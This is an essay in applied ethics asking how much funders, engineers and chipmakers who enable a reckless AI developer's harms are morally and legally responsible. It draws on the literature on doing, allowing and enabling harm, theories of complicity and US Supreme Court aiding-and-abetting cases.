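People who agree that the foundation, the engineer and the chipmaker enabled the forty deaths at the hospital could still disagree about how much these contributors should have been willing to lose to avoid enabling them. Some philosophers think people who enable harm owe their victims no more than a passer-by does. Others think enabling harm is often as hard to justify as doing it. Barry and Øverland take a position between these two.

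The strictness of a duty also affects what people owe after breaching it. Barry and Øverland say that someone who breaks another person's arm to save her own must take on significant burdens to make up for it. But an engineer deciding whether to accept a job mainly needs to know what would justify accepting it.

### Is enabling no worse than allowing?

Hanser and Rickless think that enabling harm without malice is morally on a par with failing to prevent it, all else being equal. Their best evidence comes from choices about whom to save. Suppose two cars are rolling towards a cliff. An obstacle will stop the first, which has one person in it, but nothing will stop the second, which has two. It seems permissible to move the obstacle in front of the second car, even though the person in the first will then die. Barry and Øverland share this judgement but reject Hanser and Rickless's conclusion.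 It would be wrong to push a cart into one person to save two, so moving the obstacle seems more like choosing which swimmers to rescue.

In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) objects that some of the cases offered for this view are too similar to the trolley case to prove much. Turning the trolley also seems permissible, even though it kills the one person on the other track. So moving the obstacle could be permissible and still be worse than failing to rescue someone.

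He adds that other cases rely on the elusive idea of a completely stable situation. Rickless seems to need a similar idea for the gallows case, where he says that nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever. But if a man with a noose around his neck is safe as long as the trapdoor holds, a woman at the bottom of a hill seems safe as long as a rock blocks the cart. Rickless could reply that the cart is already moving, but gravity is already pulling on the man too.

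The comparison with allowing looks weaker when people enable harm to protect themselves. Barry and Øverland imagine that a cart is about to crush one of your limbs and that you can stop it only with a large rock:

- *Allowing.* Another cart is heading for Sue, and you can't use the rock to protect both of you. You save your limb and she dies.
- *Enabling.* The rock is already standing where it will stop the cart that is heading for Sue. You take it to save your limb and she dies.
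- *Doing.* Nothing threatens anyone else, but the only place where the rock would protect you is a ditch with a man sitting in it. You put it there and crush his skull.

They think that saving your limb is permissible in *Allowing* and plainly impermissible in *Enabling* and *Doing*, though arguably worse in *Doing*. If they are right, you must lose a limb to avoid enabling a death but needn't lose one to prevent a death. Woollard doesn't agree that taking the rock in *Enabling* is plainly impermissible. This disagreement makes it hard to measure the duty exactly, because few other cases compare the same sacrifice across all three kinds of involvement.

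### Does malice mislead us?

Rickless thinks we judge the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net harshly because the enemy is malicious. If he is right, removing a barrier should seem much less serious to us when the person who does it has an ordinary motive.

The limb cases test this because your motive is the same in all three. You don't hate Sue, and you would be delighted if someone else saved her. Anyone who still thinks it worse to take the rock that protects her than to keep a spare one from her can't explain the difference by malice. Anyone who shares Woollard's doubts about the case will find this less persuasive, but those doubts aren't based on any malice in it.

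Malice can also hide a moral difference between two cases. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry suggests that this happens with Rachels's two murderous cousins, where the malice of the man who lets the boy drown overwhelms everything else. Cases with malicious characters are therefore poor evidence for either side. This limits how much Rickless's point can help AI contributors, since hardly any of them want anyone to die. We learn more about AI contributors from cases where people enable harm for money or out of a mistaken sense of duty, and malice cannot explain our judgements of those cases.

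### Self-defence and reliance

Lippert-Rasmussen also argues directly that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly by appealing to self-defence. An invented case shows how that argument could work. A runaway cart is heading for a woman trapped on a slope, and a rock in its path will stop it. A man is about to take the rock for his garden, and she can stop him only by throwing a stone that will break his arm. She seems entitled to throw it. Now suppose the rock is lying beside the cart's path, and the man can't be bothered to push it into place. It is much less clear that she may break his arm to make him help. If his duty to leave the rock alone were no stricter than his duty to help, we would expect her to be entitled to use the same force in both cases.

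Susanne Burri and Lars Christie would reject the comparison. According to Barry's reply to them, they hold that someone who culpably fails to help is liable to bear the same burdens as someone who culpably contributes to the same harm. Barry answers with the case of a motorist who negligently failed to check his brakes and whose car is now spinning towards you. He thinks you may kill the motorist if that is the only way to avoid permanent disfigurement, but that you may not kill a bystander who negligently failed to warn you, even if you needed the warning to survive.

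Barry's example is convincing, but the motorist does harm, so it doesn't show how much force you may use against someone who enables it. The difference in the case of the rock could also be because stopping the man from taking it only makes him leave the woman alone, whereas forcing him to push it into place makes him work for her. People may object to forced labour even when the duty to help is very strict. The self-defence argument is still some evidence, but not proof, that enabling harm is worse than allowing it.

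Lippert-Rasmussen's other argument concerns people who reasonably believe that a barrier will stay in place, or that someone will put one there. Suppose a climber sees a net below a cliff and therefore tries a route she would otherwise have avoided. If someone removes the net while she is climbing, she has a complaint that a climber who never had a net doesn't have. She is in danger because she sensibly relied on the net.

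However, people can also rely on someone's help. If a friend promised to hold the climber's rope but wandered off, he has failed to prevent her fall, and her reliance on him makes that failure worse too. So reliance doesn't make every case of enabling worse than every case of allowing. But people plan their lives around existing protections much more often than around help that nobody has offered, so removing a barrier will usually disappoint them more than failing to provide one. This is a further reason to think that getting an established safety law repealed is worse than defeating a new bill.

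### Is enabling as bad as doing?

Vihvelin and Tomkow, like Quinn, group removing a rock with pushing a cart, and McMahan agrees in many cases. The best argument for their view is the complaint the victim could make. Barry and Øverland imagine that John moves a rock protecting Jack and uses it to protect Bobby and Bill. Jack can say that he was under no threat until John came along, and that he will die only because of what John chose to do. He could say the same if John had pushed the cart at him.

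But if the two acts were equally hard to justify, it would usually be wrong to remove a barrier even to save many more people. Barry and Øverland imagine that poverty will kill 10,000 people in one poor country and 1,000 in another. Subsidising producers in the first country would prevent all the deaths there but double the deaths in the second, saving 9,000 lives overall. Barry and Øverland think we should probably pay the subsidy, although very few people would accept killing 1,000 people to save 10,000.

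People may find the subsidy easier to accept for reasons other than that it merely enables harm. It works through prices and the decisions of many traders, and nobody can say beforehand which 1,000 people will die because of it. The example of the car and the cliff avoids this problem, since everyone knows who will die if you move the obstacle, but it has the drawback of resembling the trolley case. Still, the two examples together make it hard to believe that enabling harm is always as serious as doing it.

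### Why it might fall in between

Barry and Øverland need to explain why enabling harm should be worse than allowing it but not as bad as doing it. They say that people "give rise to cost" if an innocent person suffers as a result of their presence, movements or agency. Barry explains this by imagining that the person had been absent. If Sue's attacker had stayed at home, she would be fine, and so would Jack if John had never moved the rock. But a drowning child ignored by a passer-by would have drowned even if the passer-by had stayed at home. Doers and enablers therefore normally give rise to cost, while people who merely allow harm do not.

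This makes the duty against enabling harm stricter than the duty against allowing it, but doesn't yet distinguish enabling from doing. According to Woollard, Barry and Øverland add that people who do harm can better control whether harm results. Someone who pushes a cart at a victim has more control than someone whose act is harmful only because a cart happens to be coming. In his *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry concludes that duties based on enabling are typically much stricter than duties based on allowing, but not equivalent to duties based on doing.

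Woollard's disagreement with them is smaller than it looks. She counts enabling as a kind of allowing, but she also thinks it matters morally whether someone acted, so she agrees that enabling is worse than standing by and that doing harm is worse still. Besides disputing who owns the barrier, Barry mainly replies that enabling isn't a kind of allowing, because his test for who gives rise to cost distinguishes the two.

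The test supports him less clearly than he suggests. In Woollard's example, Bob drives off in a car that was shielding Victor from a boulder. If the car was Victor's, Victor would have been safe had Bob never come. If the car was Bob's, the answer depends on whether we imagine the car as absent too, because the boulder would have killed Victor anyway if Bob and his car had both stayed at home. The same ambiguity affects a safety researcher who resigns from a developer, since the public would have been no safer if she had never worked there.

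The test also explains an exception that Barry and Øverland accept. Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen imagined Sue ducking a bullet, which then kills Bill behind her. Sue doesn't have to let the bullet hit her, even though ducking removes the obstacle that would have saved Bill, because he would have been shot if she had never been there. AI contributors can rarely use this excuse. A chipmaker that needs a sale to avoid bankruptcy isn't getting out of the way of a threat that would have reached the public if the chipmaker had never existed.

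If the developer couldn't have trained the model without the foundation's $20 million, the foundation clearly gives rise to cost. Barry and Øverland's explanation therefore fits people who supply means at least as well as it fits people who remove barriers, who have been the focus of most of the debate.

### What ordinary people think

Philosophers' reactions to carts and rocks could reflect their training, so Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested the public's reactions in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014). They ran three experiments, each with a different group of 240 Americans recruited from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read one of eight short stories, so thirty people judged each story.

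In every story, a cart injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom of a hill. John either pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in front of it, puts down a rock that stops Tom getting out of the way, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. Each story has a culpable version, in which John knows that Tom will be injured and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

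The first group had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second could also choose "enabling harm". The third rated how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("fully agree").

| What John does | Version | Chose "allowing" from two options | Chose "enabling" from three options | Average agreement that he should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
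| Pushes the cart | Culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart | Innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Fails to stop the cart | Culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Fails to stop the cart | Innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Removes the rock | Culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock | Innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

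When people could choose only "doing" or "allowing", they disagreed much more about blocking Tom's escape and removing the rock than about failing to stop the cart. When "enabling" was also an option, it was the most popular answer in both of the disputed cases, though only narrowly in the culpable version of removing the rock, where eleven people chose "enabling", ten "doing" and nine "allowing".

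Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should recognise enabling as a separate category. But sixteen of the thirty people who read that John innocently pushed the cart called it enabling, although philosophers treat pushing as a clear case of doing harm. Some participants may have used "enabling" as a polite word for harming someone by accident. Blame also affected whether participants chose doing or allowing, even when John pushed the cart, which fits Rickless's suspicion that our view of a person's character affects how we judge what he did.

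The answers about compensation are more informative about strictness. When John was culpable, participants thought that he owed Tom about as much for blocking his escape or removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and much more than for failing to stop it. When John was innocent, they treated blocking and removing like failing to stop the cart. Averaged across the two versions, the ratings for blocking (4.30) and removing (4.18) fall between those for pushing the cart (5.52) and failing to stop it (3.46), but neither version on its own put enabling halfway.

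This seems to count against the view that enabling harm is no worse than allowing it. The culpable John knew what would happen and could easily have avoided it in both cases, yet his average rating was 5.87 when he removed the rock and 4.27 when he failed to put one there. Rickless could reply that the story gives John no reason for removing the rock. Someone who removes it for no reason, knowing that this will injure a man, seems spiteful, while someone who fails to move a rock may just be lazy. A better test would have John take the rock to save his own leg.

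Surveys can't establish what is right, since most people could be wrong. At best, these experiments show that philosophers didn't invent the separate category. Participants also judged what John owed after the accident, not what he should have sacrificed to avoid it. Woollard warns against assuming that removing barriers, enabling harm and cases that people find hard to classify are all the same cases. We should take similar care when applying judgements about rocks to grants for AI developers, because none of the stories included someone who receives help and then makes his own decision, as a developer does.

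### Giving someone the means to do harm

Barry and Øverland think that enabling is especially serious when someone gives another person the means to do harm. They say you may not give a loaded gun to someone you have good reason to suspect will use it to kill an innocent person, even if that is the only way to save your own life, though you might have an excuse if you did. But you needn't stop him from getting the gun elsewhere if stopping him would cost you your life.

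They apply the same reasoning to money. If you are certain that buying resources from someone will enable him to kill or terrorise a person who would otherwise be fine, you may not buy them even to avoid losing a limb. They aren't sure whether you may do so to save your life. Barry later wrote that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a particularly problematic way of contributing to it.

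These examples are persuasive, but Barry and Øverland don't fully explain why supplying the gun is worse than removing the rock. Both give rise to cost, so that can't be the only reason. More likely, supplying the gun is worse because the supplier becomes part of someone else's plan to kill, whereas no one plans the harm a runaway cart does. If so, the reason applies less strongly to enabling a developer that takes unjustified risks but doesn't want anyone to die.

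Supplying a risky AI developer is more like lending a car to a drunk driver than giving a gun to a killer. If a woman is dying and only her drunk neighbour can fetch her medicine, it is much less clear that she must refuse him her car than that she must refuse a killer a gun. This is partly because most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone. But giving the killer a gun would still seem worse even if he were such a bad shot that he was no more likely than the driver to kill someone, so his intention probably matters too. The woman still would not be entitled to rent the drunk driver her car for $350,000. Supplying someone reckless may be easier to justify than supplying a killer, but it still seems to require a much more serious reason than money.

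How much the contributor knows also matters. Barry and Øverland say arms sellers had better be sure their buyers won't use the weapons to do severe harm. In their example about buying resources, they assume the buyer is certain what the money will do. A foundation usually isn't certain what a developer will do with its grant, and most of the grant may pay for harmless work. The chipmaker can more easily foresee that the developer will train models on its chips, but not that those models will kill anyone.

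The engineer's job doesn't fit either example exactly. Code that speeds up training is a direct means, like the chips, whereas maintaining the payroll software helps only indirectly, much as money would. But in either job she can see from week to week what the developer does with her work, which an arms seller or a foundation usually can't. A foundation can honestly say in its first year that it didn't know how the developer would behave, but an engineer who has seen the developer ignore its own test results can't say so for long.

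Much smaller contributions could also count as supplying means. Barry argues that citizens who support policies that harm poor people abroad give their governments the means to do that harm, and that each citizen has a strict responsibility to address it. If political support can count as supplying means, a $20 million grant certainly can. The grant's size and lack of conditions would then help determine how serious the contribution was, but not whether it was one.

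### What a contributor would have to give up

Suppose the engineer knows that one stranger will die if she takes the job. Suppose also that the developer has no justification for releasing the model and that nobody else could do her work. Real contributors face uncertain harms and can often expect someone to replace them, but setting that aside makes it easier to see how much the views disagree. The $350,000 is her extra annual pay from the job, and the $10,000 is an arbitrary example of a moderate cost. Barry and Øverland think that people must normally bear moderate costs to save others, but Barry admits that they haven't said exactly how to measure a cost.

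| If enabling is ... | Must she give up $10,000 to avoid it? | $350,000 a year? | A limb? | Her life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as serious as allowing | Yes | No | No | No |
| in between, and she removes a barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes for Barry and Øverland; Woollard has doubts | Unclear |
| in between, and she supplies money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| in between, and she supplies direct means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
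| as serious as doing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows about supplying money and direct means follow Barry and Øverland's examples of the oppressive regime and the gun, so they are probably too strict for someone who helps a reckless developer. The verdict on her salary is more secure, because most people would much rather lose $350,000 a year than a limb. If enabling harm is much worse than allowing it, it would be wrong for her to take the job for the money, whether or not enabling harm is as bad as doing it.

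She could justify taking it only on the view that enabling harm is no worse than allowing harm. She can't simply rely on Hanser and Rickless for that view, because their arguments concern people who remove barriers, and she supplies means. She would have to show that giving a wrongdoer what he needs is no worse than failing to stop him from getting it, which is very hard to believe in the case of the gun.

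The foundation's position is different if it makes the grant to save lives rather than for its own gain. Suppose it knows that the grant will lead to one death but will also pay for research that saves two other people. The grant is usually wrong if enabling harm is as serious as doing it, but it may be permissible if enabling is like moving the obstacle from one car to the other, even if the foundation would have had to make a large sacrifice to avoid the death. So a milder duty against enabling could make a great difference to the foundation without changing the engineer's choice. But Barry and Øverland defend saving the greater number only when people do it by removing or creating obstacles. They don't say whether you may give a killer a gun to save two of his other victims, and many people who would willingly move the obstacle would refuse to give him the gun.

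## Account for the developer's own decision

The grant, the code and the chips led to deaths at the hospital only because the developer decided to train the model and release it. Each contributor can truthfully say that someone else made that decision. On Woollard's account, the decision might break the sequence of events between the foundation's bank transfer and the deaths, in which case the foundation didn't do harm.

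### When someone else's choice comes in between

An intervening agent is a person or organisation whose free decision lies between a contribution and a harm. The classic treatment of the idea is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But suppose the flames are about to go out when a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré say the second man caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the first man's cigarette.

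A later choice breaks the causal connection only if the second man acts freely and deliberately, knows what he is doing, and means to exploit the situation he finds. The criminal who locks the hospital's network for ransom meets all these conditions. A developer that sells a model for setting drug doses, knowing that it often gets them wrong, is a less clear case, because it releases the model on purpose but doesn't want anyone to die. It is more like a man who carries a leaking petrol can past the smouldering bracken because the other path is longer. Hart and Honoré thought that merely careless acts usually don't break the connection, and recklessness lies between carelessness and malice. So a reckless developer's decision relieves contributors of less responsibility than a malicious criminal's does.

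Even if the developer's decision completely broke the causal chain, that wouldn't clear its funders, employees and suppliers. Hart and Honoré also held that people can be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do harm. On their view, a house-sitter who leaves the front door open hasn't caused the burglary, but he can still be responsible because the owner asked him to lock up to keep burglars out. Whether a chipmaker owes the public a similar precaution is a moral question that tracing causes can't answer.

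There are good reasons to give the developer's choice some moral weight. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do. Without some limit like this, a shopkeeper could hardly sell kitchen knives, since he would be as responsible for every stabbing as the attacker. Contributors also have less control over the outcome than someone who sets a boulder rolling, because the developer might still listen to its testers and hold the model back.

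But one person's responsibility for a harm need not reduce another's. Suppose each free decision halved the responsibility of everyone before it. A general whose order to massacre a village passed through five subordinates, the last of whom fired, would then bear only about 3% of the responsibility he would have had for shooting the villagers himself. That is absurd, and it would let people reduce their responsibility by passing orders through more subordinates. The developer's decision may also be easy to predict. A company that raises billions of dollars to sell models will usually sell them, and a contributor can plan for that just as a smoker can plan for a breeze.

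Contributors also should not count the developer's decision twice. On Barry and Øverland's account, that decision is why the chipmaker enabled the deaths instead of causing them directly, and it already makes the chipmaker's duty somewhat less strict. If the chipmaker would have had to give up a limb to avoid enabling a death, it can't reduce this to a finger by citing the developer's decision again.

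### Outsiders and members

The two men in the forest weren't working together. If they had planned the fire together, neither could defend himself by pointing to the other, no matter which of them poured the petrol. The foundation and the chipmaker are outsiders who supply the developer with money and chips. The engineer works inside the organisation, so when she says that "the developer" decided, she is talking partly about a group she belongs to.

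Christopher Kutz explains in *Complicity* (2000) why members of a group are accountable for what it does. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of crews took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable for the firestorm, because each intended to do his part in an attack they carried out together. For Kutz, it is enough that an airman knowingly set out to do his part, even if he did so grudgingly and didn't want the city to burn.

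The engineer intends to do her part in training the model, but nobody at the developer is trying to kill patients, so the deaths are a side effect of the joint project. She and her colleagues together expose patients to danger without justification. That is itself a wrong, so by Kutz's reasoning she is accountable for it even if the training would have finished without her.

Kutz's account may include too many people. The cook in the developer's canteen also intends to do his part in the company's work. Kutz can say that the cook is less central to the project, but then centrality has to be measured by something other than intention.

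Outsiders can also be responsible, even without a shared plan. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry imagines ten people who separately tip waste into a river and poison Sally, although any five loads would have killed her. He holds each of them responsible and thinks each owes compensation. But members of a group lose one defence, because they can't treat the group's decision as entirely someone else's.

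Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin try to measure involvement more finely in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They count people who plan and carry out a wrong together as joint principals, all of whom commit it. An accomplice is someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong that another person commits, and her blame depends on four factors:

- her responsibility for contributing (*R*), meaning how freely she acted and how much she knew;
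- how bad the wrong is (*B*);
- how much she contributed (*C*), including how essential her help was, how close it was to the wrong and how easily she could have reversed it;
- how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose (*S*).

They combine these as (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*). The scores below are invented, and badness is 100 in every row. "Purpose" means the developer's aim of getting the model to market despite the danger.

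| Contributor | *R* | *C* | *S* | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who has seen the developer ignore failed tests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 32 + 16 = 48 |
| The same engineer before she saw this | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Payroll clerk who has seen it too | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Chipmaker | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| Foundation | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 | 12 + 3 = 15 |

Nobody should take the totals seriously, but the structure is useful. Responsibility multiplies everything else, so the engineer's blame quadruples when she learns about the failed tests, although her code hasn't changed. The chipmaker contributes more than she does, but it is less blameworthy than she is once she knows about the tests, because it knows less about the danger and doesn't share the developer's purpose. More strangely, the payroll clerk comes out worse than a foundation that gave $20 million,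 because she gets 16 of her 20 points from sharing the company's purpose. Anyone who finds that hard to accept should want shared purpose to count for less when the contribution is tiny.

Carolina Sartorio raises a more basic problem in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* (2020). She challenges the view, which she finds in McMahan and Cécile Fabre, that people's liability in war depends on how much they causally contributed. If she is right, the contribution score can't measure an amount of causation and would have to measure something else, such as how easily the engineer could have stopped or how hard it would have been to do without her.

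The formula also measures blame without counting any good the contribution did. Lepora and Goodin apply their account to aid workers who, after the Rwandan genocide, fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled. They think someone can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to contribute, so a high score doesn't by itself mean the engineer should resign.

### Is the engineer one of those who do the harm?

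If the model escapes during training and attacks the hospital, the engineer is probably among those who do the harm, because she helped carry out the training run and the run itself released the danger. Her colleagues' decisions don't come between her and the deaths. Similarly, if ten people push a boulder off a hill together, the others' pushes don't come between any one of them and the harm it causes.

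It is harder to say this if the model kills people only after its release, because a few executives may have made that decision without asking her. Yet developers train models in order to use or sell them, and she knows it. The answer depends on the plan she joined. An engineer who reasonably believed that the company would release the model only if it passed its tests did not join a plan to release it whatever the tests showed. If the executives override the testers, they depart from the plan she joined, and she has supplied means to people who misused them. If she has already seen them do this with an earlier model and stays to train the next, it is hard for her to claim that she joined the more careful plan.

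The answer to Woollard's question about a broken sequence therefore depends on the contributor. The executives' choice could separate the engineer from the deaths in the first case but hardly in the second. Members of a team that releases the model together can't say that the team's own choice broke the sequence. Someone who only maintains the payroll software remains an enabler in either case, because she doesn't train the model with her colleagues, even though she works in the same building.

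Whether the engineer does harm or only enables it makes little difference if she is there for the money, because money wouldn't justify even enabling the deaths. The distinction matters more if she stays in order to do some good, because staying for that reason is harder to justify if she does harm than if she only enables it.

### Weapons, food and money

The ethics of war offers a way to compare suppliers. Michael Walzer distinguished workers who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. On his view, an army may attack people at work in a munitions factory but not the farmers who feed the troops. In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009), Cécile Fabre objects that soldiers can't fight without food. If people become liable to attack by supplying an unjust army, the fact that they supplied food rather than weapons doesn't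 by itself explain why they should be exempt.

Fabre's argument is about whom soldiers may kill, and killing someone is far harder to justify than saying they shouldn't have helped. A farmer could be wrong to feed an unjust army even if it would also be wrong to bomb his farm. So contributors' resemblance to the farmer doesn't show that they are innocent.

Part of Walzer's contrast still holds. A soldier is entitled to food because he is a human being, and a farmer who feeds a starving soldier may be doing what any decent person should. Chips, cloud services or a $20 million grant may be as general in their uses as food, but a company isn't entitled to them, and a supplier can't justify providing them as saving someone from starvation.

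Chips designed for training large AI models are closer to weapons in one respect, because the chipmaker knows roughly what the buyer will do with them. But a more careful developer would need the same chips, so the specialised design is evidence of the seller's knowledge more than of its guilt. A chipmaker needs much more justification for its part if it helps a developer design chips for a particular training run and sees the developer's safety results along the way.

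A cloud company that rents ordinary computing power to shops, universities and an AI developer is more like the farmer. The comparison no longer holds when the company builds a data centre for one developer's training runs, because it has then shaped its product around the activity that creates the danger. This is so even if it lists both services under the same name.

Money is the most general contribution and the hardest to keep out of a particular activity. Suppose a developer has $100 million and plans to spend $70 million on training and $30 million on offices. A foundation gives it another $20 million on condition that the money is spent on offices. The developer can comply and still move $20 million of its own money from offices to training, which now gets $90 million. An unrestricted grant would have had the same effect on training, so the condition achieves nothing. It would make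 a difference only if the foundation paid for something that the developer would not otherwise have bought.

### Where American law draws the line

American courts have had to decide how much help makes a supplier liable for a customer's wrongdoing. One such case, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), arose from an attack on January 1, 2017, when a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people and injured 69 at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of Nawras Alassaf, one of the dead, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that makes people liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, that their algorithms recommended ISIS's posts, and that the companies removed too few of those posts. A lower court allowed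 the lawsuit to go ahead, and Twitter asked the U.S. Supreme Court to throw it out.

All nine justices ruled for the companies. They accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities, but they didn't accept that the companies had culpably taken part in this attack. The family didn't allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms or that ISIS had planned the shooting on them. The companies treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users, in a relationship the Court called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent".

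The justices drew on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The court in that case held his partner, Linda Hamilton, liable even though she wasn't there, because she regularly turned the stolen goods into usable wealth. It also listed six factors for deciding whether help is substantial. The table applies them to the nightclub case and to an imaginary cloud company that hosts a dangerous training run.

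| Factor | Social-media companies | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Mass murder | Release of an unsafe model, which may be legal |
| Amount of help | Ordinary accounts and recommendations, with no alleged link to the attack | Much of the computing power that the model needed |
| Presence | Not at the attack | Its machines run the training, though perhaps not the released model |
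| Relation to the wrongdoer | The same as with other users | A large negotiated contract, perhaps with a shareholding |
| State of mind | Knew that ISIS used the platforms, but didn't try to help it | Knows that it is hosting a training run, but wants nobody to die |
| Duration | Several years | Months or years |

The Court added that the less help a supplier gives, the clearer it must be that the supplier knowingly took part in the wrongdoing for it to be liable. Direct and extraordinary help makes knowing participation easier to infer. The cloud company is much more involved than Twitter was, and its best defence is that nobody may have broken the law.

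In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court considered suppliers of weapons. Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says that up to 90% of the guns recovered at crime scenes there came from the United States. It sued seven American manufacturers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had broken the law themselves. It argued that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers, refusing to police those dealers, and designing guns that would appeal to drug cartels.

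Again all nine justices sided with the companies. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers. Mexico hadn't identified the rogue dealers or shown that the manufacturers could identify them, and it also said that the manufacturers sold to every dealer on the same terms. The Court contrasted the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied a small-town doctor who was illegally distributing morphine. He bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and carried on after the authorities warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

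A chipmaker that sells to any buyer at the same price looks like the gun makers. One that invests in a developer, lends it money to buy chips and presses it to order more looks rather more like the pharmacy. But the doctor was committing a crime and the developer may not be, so the resemblance probably supports moral blame more than legal liability.

The Court itself allowed for a difference between law and morality. It said Mexico had plausibly accused the manufacturers of "a lesser wrong", namely knowing that some dealers broke the law and not doing more to find them and cut them off. Philosophers who think enabling is serious will find much to object to in that. Legal liability for aiding and abetting depends on whether the supplier wanted the crime to succeed. The neighbour who lends her car to a drunk driver doesn't want him to hit anyone, but lending it is still seriously wrong.

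Judges also have reasons for caution that don't apply to someone deciding whether to accept a job. If they made phone companies liable for every drug deal that customers arrange by phone, the companies would have to spy on everybody or stop providing service. An engineer who turns down a job imposes nothing like that on the public. Sometimes judges also aren't deciding whether the supplier behaved well. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of supplying surveillance technology that helped China's government to persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that the US Supreme Court rejected their claims by six votes to three in June 2026 because courts may not create new grounds for suing under one of the statutes the plaintiffs relied on, and the other doesn't cover aiding and abetting. The ruling doesn't refute the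 allegation, quoted in a critical article by the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, that none of the abuses could have happened without Cisco's contributions.

Copyright law now gives general suppliers even more protection. In a case about the internet provider Cox, the Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged them or offered a service tailored to infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. By that standard, selling even specialised AI chips wouldn't make a supplier liable, since the chips are tailored to training models in general rather than unsafe ones in particular. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox wasn't liable but worried that the rule was too narrow, as Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme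 Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* reports.

The law can also be stricter than most people's moral views. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts the nightclub ruling with a 2010 decision, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. In that case the Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist organisations "material support", even if the support was training in how to settle disputes peacefully. The Court reasoned partly that help with peaceful work frees resources for violence, which is the same problem as with the foundation's grant for offices. Few people would think that teaching negotiation to such a group is as wrong as funding a bombing.

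### Promises of restraint

A contributor may have helped a developer only because it promised to be careful. Suppose a woman lends her car to a man who assures her that he won't drink. If he gets drunk and kills someone, she still enabled the death, but she hardly breached a strict duty if she had good reason to believe him. His assurance excuses her less if she had seen him break the same promise before. A false assurance changes what a contributor could be expected to know, but not whether they did, enabled or allowed the harm.

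Some early supporters of Anthropic say they had an assurance of this sort. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in the company early, reportedly understood from Dario Amodei that it had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Another early investor reportedly had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled concluding from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones. This was believable at the time because the company had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it straight away.

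In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company says pushed the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a strategic priority but never an explicit commitment. The evidence is people's memories of private conversations, so we can't tell from it whether Amodei broke a promise, changed a plan he had described, or left his listeners believing more than he had said. In judging the investors, it matters more whether their belief that Anthropic would hold back was reasonable. Someone putting millions of dollars into a potentially dangerous technology could have asked for the commitment in writing. Failing to ask is a fault, though a smaller one than knowingly funding a race.

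Such an excuse also has a time limit. An investor who relied on the assurance in 2021 can use it to explain his first payment, but not a purchase of new shares after March 2024. Anyone who bought shares in the 2026 public offering had read, or should have read, the company's warning of catastrophe. Keeping old shares gives the developer no new money, but it may leave an early investor in the position of the woman with the poisoned teapot, who must do what she can to stop her earlier act from killing someone.

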